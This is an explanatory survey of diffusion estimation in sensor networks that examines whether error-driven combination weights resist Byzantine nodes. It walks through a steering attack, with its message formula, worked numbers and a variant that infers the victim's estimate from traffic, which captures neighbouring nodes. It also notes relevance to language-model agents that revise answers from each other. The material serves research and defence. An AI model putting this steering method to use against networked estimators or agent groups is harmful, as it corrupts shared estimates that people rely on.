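# Robust diffusion estimation against Byzantine nodes: can error-driven combination weights resist deliberate deception?

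## Diffusion estimation, combination weights and Byzantine nodes

Diffusion estimation is a family of methods that let the nodes of a network, such as sensors spread over a stretch of land, estimate an unknown quantity together without a central computer. Each node takes its own measurements and keeps a running estimate, which it repeatedly averages with the estimates of the nodes it can communicate with. Engineers use these methods to locate targets, find free radio frequencies and design groups of mobile robots.

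Averaging neighbours' estimates makes them more accurate, but it also lets an error at one node spread to others. Many designs therefore have each node give less weight to neighbours whose estimates look wrong. Designers intended these weights for noisy and broken sensors, so it is a separate question whether they also protect a node from a neighbour that an attacker has taken over to deceive it. The question now also matters for groups of language-model agents, which exchange answers and revise them after reading each other's.

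### Locating a target from noisy measurements

Suppose that sensors on a plane are all trying to locate the same target. Sayed (2013), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, derives the model for this case in a few lines. Write w for the target's unknown position (two coordinates) and p for the node's own position, which the node knows. The node measures its distance r to the target and also the direction u, an arrow of length one that points from the node to the target. The distance is the length of w − p along that arrow, so r = u·(w − p) + v, where v is measurement noise. Adding the known number u·p to both sides gives

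d = u·w + v, where d = r + u·p.

The node has d and u and must estimate w. If the target is at (0.9, 0.9) and the node is at (0.6, 0.5), the distance is 0.5 and the unit vector u from node to target is (0.6, 0.8). Without noise, d is 0.5 + 0.36 + 0.40 = 1.26, which equals u·w. A single measurement cannot determine both coordinates of w, because every point on a line fits it, and noise makes even the line uncertain. So the node needs many measurements. The usual assumptions are that the noise has zero mean and is independent across measurements and nodes.

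The same equation describes other problems, such as working out how a communications channel distorts a signal, where w has more entries. M is the number of entries in w, which is two for a position on a plane.

### Correcting and averaging

The standard algorithm is diffusion least mean squares, or diffusion LMS, here in its "adapt-then-combine" form. In round i, node k first corrects its previous estimate with its latest measurement, then averages the result with what its neighbours send:

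ψₖ(i) = wₖ(i−1) + μ uₖ(i)ᵀ [dₖ(i) − uₖ(i)·wₖ(i−1)]

wₖ(i) = Σₗ aₗₖ(i) ψₗ(i)

The square bracket in the upper line is the prediction error, which is the node's measurement minus the value its old estimate predicted. The step size μ is a small positive number that sets how strongly the node responds to this error. In the example above, a node whose current estimate is (0.5, 0.5) predicts 0.7 and measures 1.26. With a step size of 0.01, it moves its estimate by 0.01 × 0.56 along the arrow, to about (0.503, 0.504). The move is deliberately small because small steps keep the estimate steady once it has converged, although they also slow convergence.

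In the lower line, aₗₖ is the combination weight, the share that node k gives to the estimate from node l. The weights are non-negative, those a node assigns (including its own share) sum to one, and any node that is not a neighbour gets zero. The average therefore always lies within the range of the values being combined, and a neighbour whose weight approaches one almost entirely determines the result. Sayed interprets the weight as a measure of the trustworthiness or reliability that a node assigns to a neighbour.

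In this version, nodes share only their corrected estimates ψ, not their measurements, so a node cannot recompute a neighbour's ψ to check that it is genuine. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) still presents these two steps as the basic scheme and reports that correcting before averaging consistently gives smaller errors than the reverse order.

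### What a node gains by cooperating

Because the noise at different nodes is independent, it partly cancels in the average. The usual yardstick for the gain is the mean-square deviation, or MSD: the average squared distance between a node's estimate and the true value once the algorithm has settled. For small step sizes, a node working alone reaches approximately

MSD alone ≈ μMσ²/2,

where σ² is the variance of its measurement noise. With N cooperating nodes that share one target, and σ² now standing for the average over the network, the figure is

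MSD together ≈ (1/N) · μMσ²/2.

Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries*, simulate locating a target with a step size of 0.01, two unknowns and noise variances between 0.15 and 0.2. At the midpoint variance of 0.175, a node working alone ends with a mean-square deviation (MSD) of 0.01 × 2 × 0.175 / 2 = 0.00175, which is a typical error of about 0.042 on a map roughly one unit wide. Cooperation lowers the MSD to 0.000175 with ten nodes and 0.0000175 with a hundred, for typical errors of 0.013 and 0.004.

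These formulas describe favourable conditions. Sayed proves that cooperation does not raise the network's average MSD when all nodes have the same step size and equally informative data, and when the weights on what each node receives and the weights on what it sends each sum to one. *Asynchronous adaptive networks* (2015) derives the N-fold gain for a centralised version of the problem, but adds that some nodes may do better alone than with the shared solution. By the formulas above, in a network of ten nodes with an average noise variance of 0.175, a node whose own noise variance is below 0.0175 would do better alone.

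### Networks with more than one target

So far, every node has been estimating the same w. Chen, Richard and Sayed (2014), in *Diffusion LMS over Multitask Networks*, call this a single-task network. In a multi-task network, the correct w differs between nodes, typically because different groups track different targets. Li and colleagues simulate a multi-task network with 100 nodes and targets at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9).

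The simplest combination weights are fixed. A node may weight all its neighbours equally, or set the weights by how many connections each node has, as the Metropolis and Laplacian rules do. Fixed weights work reasonably well in a single-task network but fail in a multi-task one, because they don't depend on what each neighbour is estimating. Plain diffusion then settles on a compromise between the targets. If the two groups above are equally large and have equally good data, a rule that treats all nodes alike gives a compromise near (0.5, 0.5), which is neither group's target. The squared error there is 0.32, about 180 times the error a node gets by estimating alone.

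Chen and colleagues point out that a biased compromise can still be worthwhile if the targets are close enough together. With the numbers used here, they must be less than about 0.08 apart.

Nodes usually have no advance information about which others share their target, so they must infer this from incoming estimates. This is the main reason multi-task networks use error-driven weights, which a node updates continually from some measured error of the neighbour. A distance-based weight falls as the neighbour's estimate moves away from the node's own, while a loss-based weight falls as the neighbour's estimate gets worse at predicting the node's own measurements. Over time, either kind should leave a node cooperating only with others that share its target, and for the same reason it should cut off a node that sends worthless estimates.

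### Impaired nodes and Byzantine nodes

An impaired node has data or messages accidentally corrupted by noise or faults. *Partial-Diffusion Least Mean-Square Estimation Over Networks Under Noisy Information Exchange* (2015) gives the standard model of a corrupted message as the neighbour's true estimate plus a random error added during transmission.

A Byzantine node can send any message, including different messages to different neighbours, and whoever controls it chooses the messages to do harm. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019; first published in 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The original concern was malfunctioning computer parts that give conflicting information to different parts of a system, so the word did not at first require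 intent. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) uses "malicious" for a hostile node that has to send all its neighbours the same message, as in a radio broadcast, and "Byzantine" for one that can send them different messages.

Papers do not always distinguish noise from deliberate deception. *Distributed interference cancellation in multi-agent scenarios* (Shamsi, Moslemi Haghighi and Marvasti, 2019) describes impaired nodes that mislead others "due to noise or a deliberate attempt". However, the impaired node in its diffusion experiment merely has up to ten times the noise of its neighbours, so a good result there is evidence only about noise.

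Any false message can be written as the correct estimate plus an added term, so the two kinds of message have the same mathematical form. The important difference is what the added term may depend on.

An attacker can push the estimate in the same direction every time, whereas random errors with zero mean vary in direction. The two equations of diffusion LMS show how much this matters. Suppose ten nodes are all connected to each other, use equal weights of one tenth and a step size of 0.01, and have measurement vectors of unit variance. Nine are honest, meaning that they follow the algorithm, and the tenth sends the true position plus a constant offset b. In every round, averaging moves the honest nodes a tenth of the way towards the false value, while their own measurements remove only one per cent of their error. The two effects balance when the honest nodes are off by about 0.92b. The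 error is this large because the small step size, which makes the settled estimate precise, also weakens the correction from the honest nodes' measurements. If the tenth node's messages instead scatter randomly around the true position, with a new error of typical size b in each round, the honest nodes are right on average and typically off by about 0.22b.

An impaired node's error is normally unrelated to what the other nodes send, whereas an attacker can read the traffic and use it to compute a message tailored to each neighbour.

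Independent faults at several nodes partly cancel, as ordinary noise does, whereas attackers can agree on a false value and all push towards it. Independence is a convenient assumption, though, and in practice one storm or one faulty batch of sensors can give many nodes the same error.

The last difference is that an attacker who knows the filtering rule can look for messages that pass it, while noise does not adapt to the rule. Shamsi and colleagues themselves mention that a hacked node could behave well until the others trust it and only then "do its job".

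A defence that works against Byzantine nodes therefore also covers impaired ones, since a Byzantine node can send anything, including noise. A defence designed for impaired nodes may still fail against deliberate deception.

### What the attacker knows and how many nodes it holds

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists several ways hostile nodes can do damage, including lying about which nodes are connected, flooding the network with false traffic and altering nearby sensors' messages. The relevant attack for diffusion is data falsification, in which a node sends false estimates. How well this works depends a good deal on what the attacker can see.

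Li and colleagues distinguish between strong and weak attackers. A strong attacker knows the layout of the network, its targets' measurements as they come in, and the settings of their algorithm, such as the step size. It might get this information by watching the network, secretly breaking into sensors and reverse engineering. A weak attacker sees only the estimates that nodes send each other in the target's neighbourhood, including all those the target receives, and has to work out the rest.

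Li and colleagues concede that the strong attacker is a demanding assumption, but it is a common one. LeBlanc and colleagues assume that hostile nodes know every value in the network and each other's plans. In *Security of Gradient Tracking Algorithms Against Malicious Agents* (2025), the adversary knows the network and the function that each member is meant to minimise. Researchers assume this much because a guarantee against a strong attacker still holds if secret information leaks. An attack, however, is more worrying if it succeeds with less knowledge.

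If all of a node's neighbours are hostile, a defence can do little except ignore them, so guarantees assume a limit on the number of hostile nodes. The F-local bound allows each honest node at most F Byzantine neighbours without limiting the total, whereas the F-total bound allows at most F Byzantine nodes in the whole network. In the attack simulations by Li and colleagues, four of the 100 nodes are hostile but no honest node has more than one as a neighbour, so the F-local bound holds with F = 1. Trimming filters, which drop a fixed number of extreme values before averaging, rely on such limits. But a node cannot count its Byzantine neighbours, so its designer has to choose F and may choose wrongly.

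A node can always choose not to average with its neighbours. It is then immune to false messages, and its MSD returns to 0.00175 in the running example. A defence is worthwhile only if it achieves a lower MSD than this and prevents the attacker from controlling the node's estimate.

Error-driven combination weights protect a node only if harmful messages show a large error. They help against an attacker that repeats one fixed false value, the attack that earlier work on diffusion mostly considered, because that value stays far from the honest estimates and its weight shrinks. The node measures error as a message's distance from its own estimate, or as a prediction error on its own data. It cannot measure the harm, which is how far the message moves its estimate from the true value, because the true value is unknown. Error and harm tend to rise and fall together when the sender is an impaired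 node, but an attacker may be able to cause harm while keeping the error small, for instance by sending messages that each differ only slightly from the victim's current estimate, but always in the same direction.

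## Weights that learn which sensors are noisy

The best-known error-driven weights are for networks where some sensors are noisier than others and nodes have no prior information about which ones.

### Averaging by variance

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1, 1 and 100. If a node weights them equally, the average has variance (1 + 1 + 100)/9, or about 11.3. Either good sensor alone would give a variance of 1.

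With weights a₁, a₂ and a₃, the variance of the average is a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + a₃²σ₃². Among weights that sum to one, this is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ². Here those weights are 0.4975, 0.4975 and 0.005, and the variance falls to 0.50. Dropping the bad sensor would also give 0.50 to two decimal places, so nearly all of the benefit comes from ignoring it.

In diffusion LMS, the estimates being averaged pick up fresh noise in every correction step. Sayed measures that fresh noise by the product

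g = μ²σ²T,

where T is the average squared length of the node's measurement vector u. The relative-variance rule sets each combination weight in proportion to 1/g. Sayed derives it by minimising an upper bound on the MSD, because minimising the MSD itself over all possible weights is hard, so the rule is a good approximation and not a proven optimum. For the ten fully connected nodes of the earlier example, with a step size of 0.01, a noise variance of 0.175 and two measurement entries of unit variance (so T = 2), g is 0.000035.

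The links between nodes can also add noise to messages. Zhao, Tu and Sayed (2011) extend the rule in *Diffusion Adaptation Over Networks Under Imperfect Information Exchange and Non-Stationary Data* by adding the variance of this link noise to g. That term can easily dominate, because the small step size shrinks measurement noise but not link noise. In the example, link noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 per coordinate adds 0.0002, which makes g almost seven times larger and cuts the neighbour's weight to about 15% of that of a neighbour without link noise.

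Zhao and colleagues also studied networks whose nodes exchange raw data as well as estimates. In these networks, noise on the measurement vectors biases the final estimates even though the noise has zero mean, while noise on the exchanged estimates only makes the final ones less precise.

### Estimating the variances from distances

To apply the relative-variance rule, a node would have to know the noise variance of each neighbour, which it normally doesn't. Sayed and Zhao and colleagues both replace the unknown g with something the node can compute. In each round, node k takes the squared distance between neighbour l's new estimate and its own last estimate, and blends it into a running average:

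sₗₖ(i) = (1 − ν) sₗₖ(i−1) + ν ‖ψₗ(i) − wₖ(i−1)‖²

It does the same for its own corrected estimate ψₖ, and then sets the weights in proportion to the inverses:

aₗₖ(i) = [1/sₗₖ(i)] / Σₘ [1/sₘₖ(i)]

This is the standard distance-based weight. The forgetting factor ν, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old distances lose influence. Zhao and colleagues say ν is usually close to one, which would erase the influence of old distances almost immediately, but they use 0.05 in their simulation. Sayed requires ν to be much smaller than one. At 0.05, a distance loses half its influence in about 14 rounds.

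The distance between estimates can be used to estimate a neighbour's noise variance. Once the algorithm has settled, the gap between a neighbour's new estimate ψₗ(i) and its own previous estimate wₗ(i−1) is a single correction step, which is almost all noise. The average squared size of this gap is therefore close to g, plus any link noise. Node k does not know wₗ(i−1), so it substitutes its own wₖ(i−1), which is reasonable if both nodes have converged to the same target.

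However, if all the nodes' estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them do not change, so the weights stay the same and the error goes unnoticed.

The weights also fall faster than they recover. Suppose one of the ten nodes breaks, and its squared distance jumps from 0.000035 to 0.01. With ν at 0.05, its weight drops to about a fourteenth of its original value in a single round. If the node stays broken for a long time and then recovers, it takes about 110 rounds to regain half its original weight.

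Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on a 20-node network with noisy measurements and noisy links. The nodes estimated two unknowns with a step size of 0.01, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. The relative-variance rule, which used the true variances, reached a lower MSD than equal weights or the Metropolis rule. The distance-based weights reached an MSD only slightly higher than the relative-variance rule without using the true variances, but they converged more slowly because the nodes also had to learn the weights.

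### Variance and prediction error as alternatives to distance

The relative-variance rule scores each neighbour separately, which wastes information when their errors are correlated. For example, if three estimates each have variance 1 and two of them always contain the same error, inverse-variance weights give each a third, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.56. Giving half the weight to the independent estimate and splitting the rest between the other two lowers the variance to 0.50.

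Takahashi, Yamada and Sayed (2010), in *Diffusion Least-Mean Squares With Adaptive Combiners*, designed a minimum-variance combiner that accounts for such correlations. They assume that every neighbour's estimate is right on average. Because the weights sum to one, the unknown target then drops out of the calculation, and the node only has to minimise the variance of the weighted average, including the cross terms between neighbours. The node estimates this variance from how much each neighbour's estimate changes from one round to the next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep the weights non-negative.

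The simulations average 200 runs on two networks, one with 35 links and a sparser one with 16. On the first, the adaptive combiner reached a lower final error than fixed weights but again converged slightly more slowly. One node had a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than the rest, and all its neighbours learned to give it little weight. A node with an unusually strong signal received more weight. On the sparser network, cooperation helped the fixed rules less, but the adaptive combiner still did well.

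A node can also judge the weights by how well the combined estimate predicts its own measurements. Zayyani and Korki (2016), in *Weighted diffusion LMP algorithm for distributed estimation in non-uniform noise conditions*, give each neighbour a score q and make its weight proportional to e^q, which keeps all the weights positive. After each measurement, the node changes the score by

μₐ · e · (ψₗ·u) · aₗₖ(1 − aₗₖ),

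where e is the node's prediction error, ψₗ·u is the measurement that the neighbour's estimate predicts, and μₐ is a step size for the scores. If the combined prediction was too low, the score rises for neighbours whose estimates predict positive values. The aim is to descend the squared prediction error, but the formula leaves out the fact that raising one weight lowers the others, so it only approximates true descent.

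The simulation used 10 nodes, 50 unknowns and 50 trials, with a different noise level at each sensor. With Gaussian noise, the noisier sensors ended up with lower weights, and the weighted algorithm beat the unweighted one. In a run with impulsive noise, which produces occasional very large errors, a centralised form of the weighted algorithm did best. The weighting method is an early form of loss-based weighting, which later designs combine with a filter against attackers.

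Fernandez-Bes, Arenas-García and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Diffusion Schemes for Heterogeneous Networks*, prefer prediction error for a different reason. Earlier adaptive rules rely on approximations that hold only once the network has settled. In their five-node example, one node has a larger step size and gets near the answer first, but an earlier adaptive rule does not take advantage of this. Distance-based weights work poorly here because an accurate early estimate is far from the estimates of nodes that are still wrong.

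When standard diffusion chose weights by prediction error, repeated averaging made the nodes' estimates so similar that the calculation could hardly distinguish one neighbour from another. Fernandez-Bes and colleagues therefore have each node keep a separate local estimate that excludes the average. They did this for numerical reasons, but it also prevents neighbours from influencing that estimate.

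### Groups with different targets, and a node stuck at a wrong value

For multi-task networks, Chen and colleagues choose weights that minimise the sum of aₗₖ² times the squared distance from neighbour l's estimate to node k's target. The resulting weights are again proportional to the inverse of the squared distance. Since the target is unknown, node k approximates it by moving its corrected estimate one more small step in the direction that reduces the error on its own latest measurement. A neighbour therefore gets less weight if its estimate is far from node k's or lies in a direction that would make node k's predictions worse.

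Chen and colleagues tested this on 16 nodes in four groups. The targets of three groups were about 0.2 to 0.3 apart, while the fourth group, an outlier with only two nodes, had a target at least 1.3 from the others. Equal weights did badly, nodes working alone did much better, and the distance-based weights did better still. When the researchers counted every weight above 0.05 as a link, the links matched the true groups exactly.

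In a harder test, 100 nodes followed four moving targets and estimated how each one moved. After 100 rounds, the weights matched the right groups overall, including two that followed different targets with the same pattern of movement, but some false links between unrelated nodes remained.

The same rule almost excludes a node stuck at a fixed wrong value. In the ten-node example, suppose one node always sends a value 0.5 away from the true position. Its squared distance is 0.25, about 7,000 times that of an honest neighbour, so it gets a weight of about 0.000016. The honest nodes' own measurements easily correct for such a small influence, and the false value shifts their estimates by only about 0.0008, compared with their ordinary error from noise of about 0.014. With equal weights, the same fault would shift them by 0.46.

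A false value shifts the honest nodes' estimates more when it is closer to them. Its weight falls with the square of the distance, so its pull, which is weight times distance, grows as the distance shrinks. At a distance of 0.1, the shift is about 0.004. Below roughly 0.04, the honest nodes' measurements can no longer stop their estimates from drifting towards the false value. The drift raises its weight further, until the estimates settle on it. The resulting error is at most about 0.04, which is about the typical error of a node working alone.

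These figures assume the honest nodes have already converged near the truth. If all estimates start at zero and the broken node is stuck at zero, its distance is zero in the first round, and it can receive nearly all the weight before the others have moved.

The minimum-variance combiner has no such protection, because a stuck node's estimate never changes between rounds, so its measured variance is zero and the combiner shifts weight towards it. Takahashi and colleagues assume that every estimate is right on average, which excludes this fault. Two rules that perform similarly on noisy sensors can therefore respond in opposite ways to a stuck one.

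### What this work assumed about failures

These papers often use "robust" in a narrow sense. Takahashi and colleagues use it for a combiner that copes with different noise levels and network layouts. They and others also call diffusion robust because the network keeps working when a node or link drops out, which is different from resisting false messages.

In *Adaptive Robust Distributed Learning in Diffusion Sensor Networks*, Chouvardas, Slavakis and Theodoridis (2011) study malfunctioning nodes, which a footnote defines as nodes whose noise has a larger standard deviation but is otherwise ordinary. They limit the influence of extreme measurements with the Huber loss, a measure of error that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Each node applies this loss to measurements and still combines its neighbours' estimates with fixed Metropolis weights. In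 a simulation with five malfunctioning nodes, their method reached the lowest final error of the algorithms compared. This result is good evidence about very noisy sensors but little evidence about a neighbour that sends false estimates, because that neighbour's weight would stay the same whatever it sent.

*Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation* (2020) describes earlier work that used adaptive weights against intruders, and calls this an effective measure. But it argues that the weights provide only "some degree of resilience" and may themselves make deception possible.

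The mathematical analysis of these rules depends on assumptions about the errors that even ordinary faults can break.

| Assumption | Why the analysis needs it | Fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors have zero mean | Variance can then stand for the whole error | A badly calibrated sensor |
| Errors are independent over time | A correction step, or a change between rounds, then reveals the noise level | A sensor that drifts slowly |
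| Errors are independent between nodes | Noise cancels in the average, and the relative-variance rule can score neighbours one by one | Interference that hits several sensors at once |
| Errors do not react to the weights | The analysis can average weights and errors separately | A faulty node that repeats back what it receives |

The last assumption is not strictly true even when every node works properly, because nodes compute the weights from the same estimates that the weights then combine. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and use approximations to handle it. Their predicted network-wide errors were still close to the simulated ones, so the approximations seem harmless when noise is the only source of error.

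A hostile node can deliberately make each new message depend on the weight it expects to receive. Li and colleagues show that a node that keeps adjusting its messages this way can steer honest nodes to an estimate of its choice.

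## An attacker that steers nodes using distance-based weights

With distance-based weights, a node gives the most weight to the neighbour whose estimate is closest to its own. Li and colleagues exploit this. In every round, the Byzantine node sends its victim a copy of the victim's last estimate, shifted slightly towards a false value. Honest neighbours' estimates are rarely that close because they contain fresh noise. The victim therefore gives the attacker nearly all the weight, and its estimate moves roughly to the value it was sent. The attacker then shifts this new estimate further in the next round.

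### The attack message

Let z be the false value that the attacker wants victim k to adopt, and let the attack step r be a small positive number. The attacker sends

ψₐ(i) = wₖ(i−1) + r [z − wₖ(i−1)].

If z is 0.5 away from the victim's last estimate and r is 0.002, the message differs from that estimate by only 0.001. When the attacker has all the weight, the victim's new estimate equals the message, so the gap to z shrinks by the factor 1 − r in every round. The number of rounds until only a share ε of the original gap remains is

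n = log ε / log(1 − r).

At r = 0.002, the gap halves about every 350 rounds, and after 3,000 rounds a share of 0.0025 remains.

The attacker needs the victim's last estimate wₖ(i−1), but nodes send only their corrected estimates ψ. A strong attacker also knows the victim's measurements and step size, so it can undo the correction. Only one previous estimate fits both the message and the measurement. In the earlier example, the attacker could recover (0.5, 0.5) from (0.503, 0.504). To do this, it must receive the victim's message before sending its own. Otherwise, it must recompute the victim's average from the previous round's messages.

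The attack succeeds if the attacker's message stays much closer to the victim's last estimate than every other estimate the victim combines:

r ‖z − wₖ(i−1)‖ ≪ ‖ψₗ(i) − wₖ(i−1)‖ for every l except the attacker.

These other estimates include the victim's own corrected estimate, which is often the hardest for the attacker to beat. Li and colleagues prove that if the condition holds in every round, all the other weights approach zero once older distances have faded from the running averages. The convergence time then follows from the formula above. The attack can start at any time, even after the network has settled on the right answer.

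The proof does not establish how small r must be, because its condition, "much closer," has no numerical threshold. Li and colleagues say that a sufficiently small r works in practice, and that an attacker can try one value and reduce it if the attack fails. An honest message will sometimes happen to be unusually close to the victim's estimate, which breaks the condition for that round. The attacker could set r to zero for that round, but a small fixed r was enough in the simulations. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation*, the earlier conference version of the work, suggests that a fixed r is enough because the weights depend on a running average, which one close message barely changes. If so, the averaging that smooths out noise for honest nodes also keeps the attacker's weight from falling much in such a round.

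If r is zero in every round, the message equals the victim's own estimate, and that estimate stops changing. An attacker that only wants to disrupt the network can also keep changing z before the victim's estimate reaches it, so the estimate never settles.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the attacker's message is 0.001 from the victim's last estimate, the victim's own correction has length 0.005, and three honest neighbours are each 0.03 away. Suppose also that these distances have been stable long enough for the running averages to match them.

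| Estimate | Distance | Inverse squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's message | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 95.8% |
| Victim's own corrected estimate | 0.005 | 40,000 | 3.8% |
| Three honest neighbours together | 0.03 each | 3,333 | 0.3% |

In the worst case for the attacker, the victim's own correction and all three neighbours point directly away from the false value z. The attacker's message moves the victim 0.00096 towards z and everything else moves it back by 0.00029, so the victim ends the round 0.00067 closer to z. With equal weights, which ignore error, it would have moved 0.019 away from z, so the error-driven weights do more harm in this situation.

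### How far one message can move a node

A short formula explains why these weights handle noise well and steering badly. It is an illustration derived from the weight rule, not a result from Li and colleagues. Let d be the distance between a neighbour's message and the node's last estimate, and let S be the sum of the inverse squared distances of all the other estimates, including the node's own. The neighbour's weight is (1/d²)/(1/d² + S), or 1/(1 + S·d²). Multiplying by d gives the distance the message moves the node in one round:

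shift = d / (1 + S·d²).

In the example above, S is 43,333.

| Distance of the message | Its weight | Shift in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | 0.00096 |
| 0.0048 | 50% | 0.0024 |
| 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.00075 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.00023 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.00005 |

The shift is largest at d = 1/√S, where it equals 1/(2√S). No single message can move this node by more than 0.0024. A very distant message has almost no effect, so a sensor that occasionally sends wild values does almost no damage.

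Small random errors get more weight, but their directions vary. Random shifts of 0.001 typically add up to about 0.02 after 400 rounds because most of them cancel. The node's measurements then correct part of that. If all 400 shifts point the same way, they add up to 0.4.

The steering attacker moves its message along with the victim's estimate, so the message stays close and its weight does not fall, unlike that of a node stuck at a distant false value. An attacker that wants to move the node by 0.5 gets about twenty times as much movement per round by sending a message 0.001 away from the node's current estimate as by sending the final false value at once.

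The running average allows a trusted attacker one larger jump. Suppose the attacker's past distances were almost zero and the forgetting factor ν is 0.01. A sudden message at distance d then adds only 0.01·d² to its running average, and the maximum shift becomes ten times larger, about 0.024. However, the attacker's weight drops to a half and takes hundreds of rounds to recover, and patient steering moves the victim much further over the same period.

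### Why the victim's own data do not stop the drift

A node whose estimate has drifted from the truth makes larger prediction errors, so its own measurements correct the estimate more strongly. If the node worked alone, it would soon recover. Distance-based weights prevent this because they also count the node's own correction as a distance. The more the node's data differ from what its estimate predicts, the larger the correction and the less weight the node gives it.

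In the running example, suppose the true position is (0.1, 0.1) and z is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.57 away. The victim is halfway between them. With a step size of 0.01, its measurements pull it back toward the true position by 0.0028 per round on average, but individual corrections vary a lot and are typically about 0.008 in size. The attacker's message is only 0.0006 away, so the victim's own estimate gets about 0.5% of the weight. After weighting, the attacker's pull is about 40 times as strong as that of the victim's data. If the victim gave itself and the attacker equal weights, the pull of its own data would be five times as strong as the attacker's.

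The imbalance grows further as the victim's estimate approaches z. The attacker's message gets closer to that estimate while the victim's own corrections stay large, so the weight the victim gives its own estimate falls with the square of the remaining gap. At z, the message equals the victim's estimate, which stops changing. An honest node's estimate always fluctuates a little, so a captured node can look more settled than an honest one.

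Honest neighbours hold the victim back more strongly than its own data does, provided that the attacker is not steering them too. Suppose they have settled at the true position and the victim starts to move away. Their combined pull is greatest when the victim is about 0.006 from them, roughly the size of their ordinary noise. Beyond that distance, the pull weakens because their weights fall faster than the distance grows. In this rough calculation, an attacker with r = 0.002 can move a victim with at most about ten such neighbours past that point. With twenty, the attacker would have to halve r, and the attack would take twice as long.

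In many networks, nodes that are close together share most of their neighbours, so one attacker can steer a whole group at once. In the fully connected ten-node network, the nine honest nodes drift together, so none of them holds the others back. Their combined corrections are at most about a quarter as strong as the attacker's pull.

### The simulations

Li and colleagues tested the attack on their 100-node network with two targets. Four compromised nodes used r = 0.002 and tried to move all their neighbours to (0.5, 0.5), midway between the targets. In the run without an attack, nodes using distance-based weights had not settled on this midpoint.

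Every immediate neighbour of a compromised node converged to the false value. By the end of the 5,000 rounds, these captured nodes gave negligible weight to every neighbour except the attacker. All other honest nodes converged to their correct targets. The average estimate of the captured nodes had almost reached the false value at around 3,000 rounds. This agrees with the convergence formula, which predicts a remaining gap of 0.0025 times the original, or about 0.0014 on the map.

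The network's MSD was much higher under attack than when nodes worked alone, but even one captured node can raise the average above that of nodes working alone. If the attacker captured only one of the 96 honest nodes, leaving it with a squared error of 0.32, and the other 95 had no error, the network average would be 0.0033, compared with 0.00175 for a node working alone.

The attack also works when the false value z moves. A victim that follows the basic message will lag behind z, so the attacker aims ahead by z's latest movement divided by r. Li and colleagues derive this extra term with an approximation that assumes smooth movement, but substituting the term into the update shows that it is exact. As long as the attacker has all the weight, the gap between the victim and z is still multiplied by 1 − r each round, however z moves.

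In the simulation, both targets moved in circles of radius 0.1, and the false value moved in the same way around (0.5, 0.5). *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation* reports that the victims had converged to the false value by 500 rounds, but by the formula, about 37% of the gap should remain at that point with r = 0.002. The convergence probably looks faster because the graph shows the victims' average position. The false value is always midway between the two true targets, so an equal mix of uncaptured nodes from both groups would have the same average. The final pattern of weights is better evidence of capture, since it matched the pattern for fixed targets.

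A second team, Yu, de Lamare and Yu (2022), obtained the same result in *Design and Analysis of Robust Resilient Diffusion over Multi-Task Networks*, with nodes that protect themselves against rare but enormous measurement errors. These nodes multiply each correction by 1/(1 + λe²)², where e is the prediction error and λ is a positive constant, so a huge error produces almost no correction. The team combined this with distance-based weights in a network of 62 honest and two Byzantine nodes. The two groups' targets were at (0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8), and the attacker aimed for (0.4, 0.5) with r = 0.01.

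The attack captured all the neighbours of the Byzantine nodes and no other nodes. The result was the same when nodes with different targets were intermixed, and in a 36-node network that estimated 50 unknowns describing radio-frequency use. The protection fails because it acts on a node's own measurements, while the attack enters through the averaging step. Yu and colleagues also restate the proof in terms of average estimates, but under the same condition and without saying how small r must be.

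Newer defences do not always consider this attack. *Low-Communication Resilient Distributed Estimation Algorithm Based on Memory Mechanism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that learns what normal messages look like from a node's recent history. In the paper's model, an attacker adds a random vector to the target that a node's measurements point to, or adds a vector to the messages on a link. Neither addition has to follow the victim's estimate, so good results in that model are little evidence that the detector resists steering, particularly because it looks for messages unlike recent ones.

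### An attacker that sees only messages

Li and colleagues also test the weak attacker, which has to guess the victim's last estimate from the messages it sees.

The victim's last estimate was a weighted average of messages the attacker has already seen, so the attacker only needs to find the weights. It starts with a guess and uses it to predict the victim's next message, which should equal the average plus a small correction. It then adjusts the guessed weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, sets any negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one. The attacker uses the resulting average in place of the true estimate in its attack message.

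This method treats the victim's correction as fading over time. With a constant step size, the correction never disappears, so the guess always has some error. Even a small error greatly reduces the attacker's weight. In the numerical example, a guess off by 0.02 would put the message about 0.02 away from the victim's estimate, and the attacker's weight would fall from 96% to about 5%.

In the simulation, the weak attacker captured only a few of its neighbours, and most of the others converged to their correct targets. Li and colleagues attribute this mixed success to the attacker's guesses, which were accurate for some victims and poor for others. Success may also reinforce itself, because once a victim gives the attacker most of the weight, its estimate nearly matches the attacker's last message, which the attacker knows.

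The network's MSD was still higher than without cooperation. However, the results do not isolate the effect of the attacker's extra knowledge, because the noise variance also differed. It was between 0.75 and 0.85 in this test, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 in the strong attack. More noise makes the victim's estimate harder to guess, but it also moves honest messages farther from that estimate, which makes it easier for the attacker to send a closer one.

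Li and colleagues conclude that an attack can succeed without full knowledge. The simulation supports this for some victims, but the proof does not cover the weak attacker, because that attacker's guesses may not satisfy the condition the proof requires.

### Does the damage stop at immediate neighbours?

In all of these simulations, the attack captured only the Byzantine nodes' immediate neighbours. Li and colleagues claim that an attacker can never change where a more distant node converges. If true, this would greatly limit what one compromised node can do.

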